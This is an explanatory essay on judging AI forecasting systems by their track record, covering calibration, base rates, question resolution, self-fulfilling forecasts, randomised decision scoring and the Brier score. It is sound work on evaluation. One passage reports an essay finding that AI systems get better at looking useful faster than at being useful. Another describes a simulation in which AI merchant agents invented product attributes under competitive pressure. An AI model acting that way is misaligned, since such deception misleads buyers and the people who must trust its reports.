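# Checking AI forecasts and stated confidence by their track record

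## Why one probability cannot be checked but many can

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Meteorologists, analysts and consultants have long sold forecasts, and AI companies now sell them too. A customer types in a question and minutes later receives a percentage, with reasons and sources. The event then either happens or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the percentage was right.

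A manufacturer waiting for 100 shipments of parts might ask an AI system how likely each one is to arrive late. Each answer is a forecast, which resolves when the manufacturer records whether the shipment was late. If the system gives shipment 47 a 30% chance of being late and it arrives late, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. An on-time arrival wouldn't show it was right either. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single case. But if the system gives all 100 shipments a 30% chance, about 30 should arrive late. If 70 do, the gap is wider than sampling error would almost ever produce. Unless one cause, such as a port strike, delayed many shipments together, the manufacturer has good evidence that the system's probabilities were too low.

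*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains that nobody can measure an "individual probability", which concerns an outcome that occurs only once, such as rain tomorrow or Alice's death within 12 months. But anyone with enough data can measure the average outcome in a large group, and if the forecasts for that group have a different average, the forecaster is wrong. Different individual probabilities can still produce the same record. If 30 of 100 shipments are late, each may have had a 30% chance of being late, or 30 may have been bound to be late from the start and the other 70 bound to be on time. No record can therefore show the true probability for shipment 47, if there is such a thing.

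*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014), a survey of what the probability of a single event could mean, accepts that one such probability cannot be checked. It compares forecasts with outcomes without assuming that true probabilities exist. A good record therefore gives the buyer a reason to trust the source. How much the buyer should trust the forecast for shipment 47 depends on how closely that shipment resembles the earlier ones.

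### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To test it, the manufacturer takes all the shipments that the system gave about a 30% chance of being late and counts how many were late, then does the same at 10%, 50% and so on. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes plotting the stated probabilities against the observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's results lie on the diagonal, but the plot is also useful when they don't. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that if only 20% of the events marked 30% happen, the customer should read the forecaster's "30%" as 20%.

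A system can easily be calibrated without forecasting well. Suppose 30 of the manufacturer's last 100 shipments were late. This 30% is the base rate, the share of similar events that happen, and someone who knows nothing else can use it as a forecast. A system that gives every shipment a 30% chance of being late will be calibrated as long as the base rate holds, but it will not help anyone decide which shipments to chase. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

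Say that 50 of the next 100 shipments travel by sea and 50 by road, and that 25 of the sea shipments and 5 of the road shipments turn out late. Four imaginary systems might have these records:

| System | Forecasts of lateness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 | Good: 30 are late | None |
| B | 50% by sea, 10% by road | Good: 25 of 50 and 5 of 50 are late | Some |
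| C | 90% by sea, 40% by road | Poor: 40 points too high by sea, 30 by road | Same as B |
| D | 100% for the 30 late ones, 0% for the rest | Perfect | Perfect |

System C is worth more than System A, bad numbers and all. Once the manufacturer has the record it can turn C's 90% into 50% and C's 40% into 10%, whereas no correction of this sort will make A separate sea from road. (The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, takes account of both properties in one number.)

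Dawid draws the same contrast with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 50% every evening, and the other has a crystal ball and is always right. Both pass the basic calibration test, which is why he calls it a minimal "sanity check". His stricter test checks calibration within subsets that the tester picks without looking at the outcomes. The first forecaster fails it when the tester picks every second day. System A fails it when the tester picks the sea shipments, because its forecasts imply 15 late arrivals among them and 25 were late.

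A buyer with two competing sellers can choose which subset to check by looking at where their forecasts disagree. Roth and colleagues prove that if two forecasters differ substantially on a large share of cases, those cases contain a large group on which their average forecasts also differ. Counting the outcomes in that group must then show that at least one forecaster is wrong. For sea shipments, system A forecasts a 30% chance of late arrival and system B forecasts 50%, so 25 late arrivals out of 50 count against A. The manufacturer can then correct A's forecasts for that group and repeat the comparison. The proof guarantees that the forecasts will end up nearly agreeing, but not that they will be true, so both may still have room to improve when the process stops.

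To use a base rate, a forecaster has to choose which past cases to count, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Shipment 47 comes by sea, from a particular supplier, in December, and the share that arrive late may differ among sea shipments, that supplier's shipments and December shipments. Counting only shipments that match on every detail would leave too few to give a useful rate. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's great advantage here is speed, because a system can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical base rates where a person would take short cuts. A fast system can look up many reference classes, but a person or a system still has to decide how much weight each deserves.

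Even a long record can mislead readers who don't know the base rate. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that "85% of questions right" means little unless you know how hard the questions were. If a carrier is late with 2% of its deliveries, a system that always answers "on time" is right 98% of the time.

For some events, a forecast can also be compared with the price on a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price can be read as a probability. For example, a price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if shipment 47 arrives late implies about a 30% chance of a late arrival. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts on many public events, but a public market in one manufacturer's parts is unlikely. A single outcome is no better a test of a market price than of any other forecast.

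### Four kinds of AI output

How soon a customer can catch an error depends on the kind of output. If the system cites a penalty clause in a carrier's contract, for example, the manufacturer can check at once by opening the contract and looking for the clause.

A customer can check other statements later. The system states that shipment 47 will arrive on 12 March, and the manufacturer can see that day whether it has arrived. One observation is enough to check the statement, but by then the factory has already planned around the date.

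A stated probability is something that customers can check only in bulk, for the reasons above.

People can never, or almost never, check the remaining kind of claim, which is about what would have happened under another policy. The manufacturer used one carrier all winter, and the system claims that a rival carrier would have halved the delays. Nobody can observe that same winter with the rival carrier. But some choices repeat, so the manufacturer could assign future shipments to the two carriers at random and compare the groups, which would make part of the claim checkable over many shipments.

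Elections don't allow such an experiment, and Astral Codex Ten uses an election to show how "what if" questions can mislead. Suppose a party wants to know which of two candidates gives it the better chance. It nominates only one, so the forecast for the other never resolves. An accurate conditional forecast can also be bad advice. One candidate might win the nomination mainly in an economic crisis, when voters would turn against the incumbent anyway. A forecaster could then rightly give her a 90% chance of winning the election if nominated and her rival 50%, even though the rival would do better in any given state of the economy. The essay suggests asking the AI directly how each nomination would affect the party's chances, but says there is no guaranteed way to grade the answer afterwards.

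A single response often mixes these kinds. The essay's writer asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of credits, it returned 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and an experienced human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question was interpreted. A reader can open the sources today, but the forecast won't resolve until 2040, and that one outcome will hardly show whether 7% was a better forecast than 20%. The three answers are close, which is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same material can make the same mistake.

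### What customers can reward

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson in 1970 distinguished search goods, which a buyer can assess before purchase, from experience goods, which a buyer can assess after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. As *The Economics of Credence Goods* explains, the buyer of a credence good may not be able to tell even afterwards whether it was the type or quality needed, while the expert seller knows and can take advantage of the buyer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that consumers of expert services often cannot verify what they received, even after using it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to language model pricing and also warns about sellers' motives, since many smaller providers have little reputation to lose.

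A single probability is close to a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, for someone who asks for only one. The manufacturer has 100 shipments whose outcomes are known, so the same seller's probabilities are much more like an experience good, which a buyer can judge after use.

Most customers are in the first position, which worries people who doubt that competition will improve AI judgment. A seller can lose a customer the same day over a false citation, but no one can trace a loss to an "80% sure" that should have been 60%. If customers reward only the accuracy they observe, sellers will probably compete on checkable facts and neglect judgment.

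Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides effort among several tasks. The burden on the worker depends on total effort, and pay rises with measured performance, so better pay for one task pulls effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covers, and piece-rate workers may raise output at the expense of quality. In a simple version for an AI company, the company puts effort *f* into facts and *j* into judgment, earns revenue of *af* + *bj*, and has a cost that depends only on *f* + *j*. If customers cannot observe judgment, *b* is zero, and every hour spent on judgment adds cost without revenue. An employer who cannot measure one of the tasks may do best to pay a fixed wage and reward the measurable task less strongly. Scattered customers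 cannot do this, because none of them sets the seller's pay.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found evidence of this pattern in US nursing homes. After the government began publishing report cards on the homes' quality, scores rose on the dimensions the cards reported and fell on those they left out. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which fits a shift of attention better than a general decline.

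The evidence for AI is more anecdotal. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI systems seem to be getting better at looking useful faster than at being useful, especially where checking is hard. Its author expects the easily noticed faults to improve fairly quickly by default, but is "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone will fix those that are harder to measure. The essay is based mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since superseded, on unusually difficult tasks, mainly in engineering and research, so it applies to forecasting only by analogy.

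The argument's weakest assumption is that facts and judgment compete for the same effort. A better general model may improve both. Telling the Future links the recent progress of AI forecasters to the growth in computation, which also helps with factual questions. When both improve, customers who pay for facts also get somewhat better judgment. The neglect of judgment should appear in work that serves judgment alone, such as teaching a system to state 60% when 80% sounds more impressive.

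### Who can see what a single user cannot

Someone who sees many forecasts may be able to judge their accuracy even when a single user cannot. This could be a large buyer, an evaluator who publishes scores, or a user or pool of users who keeps coming back for years. Unlike the single user, they have some mixture of a large number of forecasts, records, patience and a reason to pay for checking.

A large buyer, such as a manufacturer with 100 shipments a week, accumulates 5,200 resolved forecasts a year through its ordinary business. Its warehouse already logs arrivals, which make up half of the record needed to score the AI, and the company will still be ordering parts when the last forecast resolves. Bad forecasts can also lose it money. Suppose a late shipment costs the factory $5,000 and a backup order that fully prevents the loss costs $2,000. The backup is worth buying whenever the chance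 of lateness exceeds 40%. If the AI gives 30% when the real frequency is 70%, the manufacturer skips backups it should have bought, at an average loss of $1,500 per shipment, or $150,000 over 100 shipments. Paying an analyst to check the forecasts is cheap compared with that loss. A traveller who asks once whether a parcel will arrive before a holiday has no comparable reason to pay for a check.

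An evaluator has to gather many forecasts by putting the same questions to many systems, then wait for the outcomes. The forecasting website Metaculus does this with tournaments in which AI systems and people answer the same questions. The evaluator pays for the checking only once, and any number of customers can use the result, including those who ask only one question. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that where buyers cannot observe quality, third-party certification is often the only way to reveal it, and that both buyers and sellers want it, sellers in order to signal that they are good. Either buyers or sellers might therefore pay for an evaluation.

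Publishing quality measures can change customers' choices. Lu found that demand for nursing homes became sensitive to the published measures, and Lu (2023) told the US Senate's committee on ageing that this response motivates homes to improve their care. Such effects are a reason to have evaluators, but evaluators also need a reason to be honest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), treats it as an open question whether certifiers report accurate and unbiased information.

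Someone who asks an AI for three probabilities a week has about 150 after a year, enough for a rough check of its calibration if that person recorded both the forecasts and the outcomes. Hardly anyone does, so a platform that serves many users and can pool their outcomes would more plausibly hold such records.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates such pooling in a marketplace where AI agents acted as merchants and invented product attributes under competitive pressure. The platform could not observe the truth about any product, only noisy complaints, and it lowered a merchant's reputation when complaints mounted up. The merchants fabricated when there was no penalty and held back when fabricating lost them sales, but merely describing the same incentive in their instructions did not have that effect. The correction varied by model, and nobody has yet tried the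 scheme in a live market. Complaints are also better suited to catching invented attributes than to checking probabilities. A buyer may notice that a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but a buyer who was told there was a 30% chance of delay has no grounds for complaint when the shipment is late. To judge forecasts, a platform would have to pool the forecasts and their outcomes.

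## Turning judgments and advice into questions with checkable outcomes

Pooled forecasts are useful only if someone can check whether each predicted event happened. Much of what an AI system tells a business is instead judgment or advice, such as "this supplier is risky," "demand looks soft," or "you should change carriers." The business has to turn these remarks into forecasts before it can build a track record from them.

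### Writing the questions

The manufacturer should begin with its decisions, because otherwise it could easily fill a log with forecasts that nobody uses. It lists the choices it expects to make over the next year, such as which suppliers to keep, when to place backup orders and how much stock to hold. For each choice, it looks for events that staff would act on if they knew about them in advance, such as a late shipment that would justify a backup order.

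Each event then needs a deadline, a source that settles the outcome and a rule for unclear cases. Asking whether the warehouse log will show shipment 47 as received by 6 p.m. on 12 March leaves less room for argument afterwards than asking whether it will be "late". The staff still have to decide beforehand what happens if only half the parts arrive on time. They might count a shipment as received once 95% of the parts are in, and exclude any order that the manufacturer itself cancels. Whoever applies the rule should not know the forecast.

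The last step is to log the probability, the date, the exact wording of the question and the version of the AI system before anyone knows the outcome.

Loose wording can spoil an interesting question. Astral Codex Ten asked about halving the rate of colds, which could mean half as many colds or half as many people who catch one in a given year. A worse problem, which FutureSearch mentioned in its answer, is that the United States has no routine population-wide count of colds, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline. The question may never resolve cleanly.

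Abbreviations can also make a question ambiguous. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked language models whether "MATS applications" would open in March. One model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme and answered yes. After being given news results, it read MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer to no.

Some outcomes will be recorded incorrectly however the question is worded. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved contracts mistakenly or controversially, and that one automated method based on AI search got 1–5% of outcomes wrong. Such errors distort a track record most when the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. If a system correctly gives each of 200 events a 99% chance, about two will not happen, but a 2% error rate in the recorded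 outcomes would make about four more appear not to have happened.

Now take the judgment "this supplier is risky". The manufacturer could replace it with three questions:

- Will more than 10% of the supplier's deliveries due between 1 January and 31 March arrive over two working days late, according to the warehouse log?
- Will the manufacturer's incoming inspection reject more than 2% of the parts delivered in that period?
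- Will the national insolvency register list the supplier by 31 December?

Suppose the system answers 35%, 10% and 4%. The staff can act on these numbers and later check them in bulk, but the questions leave out part of what "risky" meant. The word covered every way the supplier might do harm, including a factory fire or a scandal over working conditions, while the questions cover only lateness, defects and insolvency. The thresholds also hide how severe a problem is, since 11% of deliveries late and 60% late both count as "yes". And whoever called the supplier risky had presumably weighed how likely each problem was against how much it would cost, which the manufacturer must now do itself.

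It can recover some of this by also logging the original remark. If the suppliers that the system calls risky do no worse than the others over a few years, on these questions or on total losses, the label "risky" had little predictive value.

### How the choice of questions distorts a record

A system can get a good average score mostly from questions that hardly matter. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts for a manufacturer, 900 about shipments already in a depot across town and 100 about shipments due next quarter. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 on the nearby shipments and 0.25 on the distant ones. The average is 0.034, which looks excellent. But the manufacturer has to place backup orders weeks ahead, so it needs the distant forecasts, and on those the system did no better than someone who always says 50%.

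Evaluators tend to choose topics for which data already exist. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, came from a single database of armed conflicts, while only 98 concerned the environment and energy. Questions that did not come from prediction markets followed a few templates, mostly asking whether a statistic would rise. Market questions reflect traders' interests: Polymarket's are disproportionately about cryptocurrency prices and sport, and Manifold's include many personal ones such as "Will I go to the gym today?" The manufacturer faces the same temptation to rely on existing data, because its warehouse logs arrivals automatically and nobody logs whether a supplier is hiding a quality problem.

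Dropping unresolved questions can make a perfectly calibrated system look far too optimistic. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 suppliers a 30% chance of failing within five years, and the failures are spread evenly over that time. After one year, about six suppliers have failed. The other 94 questions are still open because those suppliers could fail in the next four years. A record of only the resolved questions would therefore contain about six forecasts of 30%, all for suppliers that failed.

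Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so by 2025 the question could appear in a set of resolved questions only because the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8% of one published set, and at least 10% of another, had this kind of flaw. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. The manufacturer would therefore leave out the six failures until the five years are up, then score all 100 forecasts together.

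Writing questions afterwards from news reports introduces its own bias, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which no one would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by subjective judgment, that over 90% of the questions in the set were too specific to have been asked in advance.

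### Accuracy by type of question

Selection would matter less if a system that forecast one kind of event well forecast all kinds well. Karkar and Chopra found large differences. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, removed trivial ones such as "Daily coinflip", and kept 392. Then they put 25 questions from each of six categories to four models that had no access to search. Two of the models had these Brier scores:

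| Category | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Both models did worse on finance and sport than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. News articles helped in some categories and hurt in others. GPT-5's score improved from 0.26 to 0.23 on finance but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. Some failures came from rumours. When asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model correctly answered no, but it switched to yes after reading headlines that called such a rise "likely".

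With only 25 questions per category, the exact figures are imprecise and only the widest gaps mean much. The good scores on geopolitics may partly reflect easy questions, because most dramatic events don't happen. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half the events happen but only 0.0475 when 5% do.

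Some of the published scores are also inconsistent with the models' answers. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a "confidence", so the model may have reported its confidence in a "no" where the formula required the probability of a "yes". Any buyer could make the same mistake when writing questions, so it is safer to ask for the probability that the event happens. Counting right answers instead gives the same pattern as the table, with both models getting 84% on geopolitics and about half on sport.

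These models are also old by now. Astral Codex Ten guesses that specialised systems in 2026 are slightly better than the best human forecasters in finance and slightly worse at everything else. If that is right, finance has gone from one of the earlier models' weakest categories to the one where AI does best relative to people. The blog also doubts that success on questions about elections and wars carries over to long-term or very unusual events, for which there is much less evidence. A buyer who wants forecasts of supplier failures therefore needs to see a system's record on that kind of question.

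### Forecasts that decide which outcomes anyone sees

Advice is harder to score than plain prediction because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, a decision maker can check only the predictions for the action it chose. For example, an AI system might predict that 10% of a manufacturer's shipments will be late if the manufacturer switches to a rival carrier. That prediction can be checked only if the manufacturer switches.

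Suppose a lender uses a system to estimate each applicant's chance of default and rejects everyone above 20%. The lender later sees which borrowers default, but it never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the system gives 40% to a group of whom only 15% would have defaulted, the lender keeps turning away good customers, and the error never appears in the system's track record.

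Even the visible part of the record can mislead. Suppose loan officers usually reject applicants with a 30% forecast risk of default, but approve a few who impressed them at interview, and 10% of these default. The forecast may have been right for the group as a whole, even though it looks too high, because the officers picked the safest applicants.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts, an effect now called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

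Warnings are the hardest forecasts to check against outcomes, because people issue them to prevent what they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the system appears to have overstated the risk. Similarly, a 70% forecast that a shipment will be late may lead the manufacturer to pay for express freight. The shipment then arrives on time, and the forecast looks bad in the log.

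A system may be able to allow for people's reaction to its forecast and publish a number that still comes true. Let *R*(*p*) be the chance that a shipment is late once the system has published the forecast *p*. The forecast comes true if *p* = *R*(*p*). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that such a *p* exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Suppose a shipment has a 70% chance of being late if nobody intervenes, and the staff try harder the higher the forecast, so that *R*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.5*p*. Then a forecast of about 47% comes true.

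Businesses, however, often act on thresholds. Suppose the staff pay for express freight whenever the forecast exceeds 40%, and this cuts the chance of lateness from 70% to 10%. No single forecast can then match the outcome, because 70% of shipments are late after any forecast of 40% or less, and 10% are late after any higher one. A system could still look calibrated by alternating between 40% and 41%, since 40% of those shipments would be late on average, but the staff couldn't use its forecasts to tell which shipments were in danger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions, even when those predictions shape events, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

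A good score after people start acting on the forecasts may be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that if a medical model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because using it has not changed what happens to patients. It also shows that a model can harm a group of patients and still discriminate well between patients with different outcomes. For example, doctors might withhold treatment from patients to whom a model gives little chance of survival, and those patients would then die as predicted.

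The manufacturer can limit the damage by logging what its staff did after each forecast and by asking for two forecasts, one assuming that they do nothing and one assuming that they pay for express freight. It can also seal a random sample of forecasts until the outcomes are in. Nobody can act on the sealed warnings, but the manufacturer can check their calibration in the ordinary way because they cannot affect events. Grunberg and Modigliani called such predictions "private".

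### Why a correct conditional forecast can be bad advice

Astral Codex Ten describes a trap for a party choosing its candidate, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Of 1,000 possible futures, 200 have an economic crisis and 800 don't. The party usually chooses a radical in a crisis and a moderate otherwise. Either candidate would probably win in a crisis.

| Nominee | Wins in a crisis | Wins without a crisis | Wins overall |
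|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 144 of 160 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 176 of 240 (73%) |
| Moderate | 38 of 40 (95%) | 324 of 720 (45%) | 362 of 760 (48%) |

A forecaster could correctly say that the radical has a 73% chance of winning if the party nominates her, against 48% for the moderate, and be perfectly calibrated over many such elections. But the moderate does five points better with or without a crisis. If the party nominated the radical in all 1,000 futures, she would win 500, while the moderate would win 550. The radical's 73% is higher because the party tends to nominate her in a crisis, which raises either candidate's chances.

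In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight expresses the distinction in the notation of causal inference. (Futarchy is the idea of letting prediction markets guide government.) The conditional forecast is P(win | nominated), the chance of a win given that one observes the nomination. The party needs P(win | do(nominate)), the chance of a win if it makes the nomination happen. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the choice of candidate has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. A foreign dictator's fall would influence both who wins a US election and whether the country is attacked. The chance of an attack is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does, but it would be 2/7 if voters were made to elect either one.

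Robin Hanson, the economist who in 1999 proposed using markets for decisions, thinks the problem is real but avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises when information arrives after the forecast and is then used to make the decision. In the table, that information is whether there is a crisis. If the party asks on the eve of the nomination, when everybody knows the state of the economy, the forecasts will be either 90% and 95% or 40% and 45%, and the moderate has the better forecast in both cases. When the decision maker knows something the forecasters don't, Hanson would let people with inside information trade.

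Dynomight is less confident about hidden motives. Suppose a company's chair is rumoured to hate its chief executive. If she fires him, that suggests the rumour is true and that she may go on to damage the company in other ways. The share price could then be lower after a firing even though the firing itself helped. Public markets will often have this problem. A manufacturer that consults an AI system privately can do more to avoid it, by telling the system everything its managers know and asking just before they decide. But managers may not be able to put all their reasons into words, and asking just before the decision doesn't reveal how the rejected option would have turned out.

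### Choosing at random, some of the time

Ignoring the forecasts for rejected options can reward lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company rewards the expert for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, having improved only the solar forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse option, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point.

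Chen and colleagues prove that in a market of several experts, no payment scheme can make honesty the best strategy for every forecast unless each option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, experts have no reason to be accurate about options that are never tried. Their solution is to draw an option at random and divide its forecast's score by the chance of drawing it. If an option has the chance *φ* and its forecast would earn an average score *s*, the expected result is *φ* × (1/*φ*) × *s* = *s*. The forecaster can therefore expect the same score as if the company had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

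Suppose the system expects 10% of the manufacturer's shipments to be late with its usual carrier and 20% with a rival. The manufacturer assigns each shipment at random, with a 95% chance of using the usual carrier and a 5% chance of using the rival. Each result for the rival then counts 20 times, and each result for the usual carrier counts about 1.05 times.

The trial's cost is modest. Out of 1,000 shipments, about 50 go with the rival, and if the forecasts are right, five more of them arrive late than would have otherwise. At $5,000 per late shipment, the trial costs $25,000, on top of the roughly $500,000 that lateness would cost anyway. If the forecast is badly wrong and the rival is late only 5% of the time, the trial saves money, and switching all shipments to the rival would save about $250,000 per 1,000 shipments.

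The results are also noisier. With 50 shipments and a true rate of 20%, anything from 5 to 15 late arrivals would be normal, and a true rate of 10% could easily produce seven or eight. One late shipment with the rival has a squared error of 0.64 against the 20% forecast, which becomes 12.8 after weighting. To measure the rival's weighted score as precisely as if every shipment had gone to the rival, the manufacturer would need about 28 times as many shipments. If it makes only 20 decisions, there is a 36% chance that it never tries the rival.

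A buyer who only wants to audit the forecasts can avoid most of the weighting by averaging the results for each carrier separately. The weights matter when a single score, or the seller's pay, covers both options. A bonus of up to $100 per forecast would then become up to $2,000 for the rarely chosen option, which is an uncomfortable gamble for both parties. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) apply the same weighting to a market in traded contracts, where each winning contract pays $1 divided by the chance of the chosen action. Both schemes assume that forecasters care only about their average payment, not how much it varies.

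Randomisation also removes the trap in the candidate example, because a random draw is not evidence of anything else. But the manufacturer has to obey the draw. If a manager overrules it whenever a shipment looks urgent, the rival will carry the easy shipments and its record will look better than it should. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, suggests a version that leaves managers more freedom. They roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, they decide however they like and nobody scores the forecasts. On a 20, they flip a coin between the options and score the forecasts against the result. On average, an option that managers would never pick themselves then comes up once in 40 decisions, and only one decision in 20 adds to the record.

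The lender can use the same method on applicants it would otherwise reject. It lends to one in 20 of them at random and counts each result 20 times. It accepts the extra defaults in order to learn whether its forecasts are any good.

A buyer who does not want to randomise can use weaker methods. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences, so that the score no longer depends on the choice. The manufacturer might ask how often each carrier will be late for its other customers, although those customers may ship different goods on different routes. Chen and colleagues also show that a buyer can ask a single expert for a recommendation and tie the expert's pay to the outcome. This requires no randomising and can give the expert a reason to name the best option, but it gives the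 buyer no probabilities from which to build a calibration record.

### Advice that randomising cannot rescue

The method needs many similar decisions, such as choosing carriers, loan applicants or advertisements, so it mostly doesn't work for choosing a merger partner, a factory site or a chief executive. A company could in principle let a random draw decide whether to merge with a competitor, but it would get only one outcome, and weighting that outcome 20-fold would not turn it into evidence.

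Other choices are too serious to decide at random, even if they recur. Dynomight's example is whether NATO should declare a no-fly zone over Ukraine. In 2022, a market that traded in internet points implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO did so and about 5% if it did not. The gap might reflect the danger of the no-fly zone itself, or the fact that leaders willing to declare one would probably take other risks too. A randomized experiment could separate these explanations, but the risk of nuclear war would make it unacceptable.

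Some outcomes are nearly random without deliberate randomisation. A handful of votes can decide a nearly tied election, so Hanson has suggested markets that count only if the election is that close. A party could similarly look at past nominations that were almost tied. There would be few of them, and the results might not apply to a nomination won easily, because a bitter, narrow contest may itself hurt the winner.

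For its actual decision, the party still has to ask the direct causal question that Astral Codex Ten recommended. FutureSearch added a feature for such forecasts after seeing a draft of the essay. A party strategist who uses it will have to judge the answer by the system's reasons and its record on questions that do resolve.

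## Scoring a batch of forecasts and knowing how many are enough

Once a batch of questions has resolved, the buyer has a list of stated probabilities, each paired with a 1 if the event happened or a 0 if it didn't. A scoring rule reduces the list to one number. Most evaluators use the Brier score, the logarithmic score or both.

### The Brier score

To find the Brier score, the buyer squares the difference between each probability and its outcome, then averages the squares. A 30% forecast that shipment 47 will be late scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the shipment is late and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it is on time. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

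The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which Glenn Brier wrote at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters were "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*. The event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *p*)², or fails to happen and costs *p*². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

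*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*). The other part, (*p* − *q*)², reaches its minimum of zero only when *p* = *q*, so stating one's actual belief gives the best (lowest) expected score. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0% raises the expected score to 0.30, and hedging to 50% raises it to 0.25.

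Squaring the difference between probability and outcome rewards honest forecasts. If the buyer scored the plain difference, the same forecaster, who believes the chance is 30%, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Forecasters would then do better by rounding to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and they consider propriety essential for evaluating forecasts.

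A badly designed bonus can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that pay has to rise in proportion to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold makes it worth gambling.

Published Brier scores also use different scales. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42, compared with 0.21 under the formula above. MacKay puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Before comparing one seller's 0.21 with another's 0.42, a buyer should check whether both used the same formula.

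### The logarithmic score

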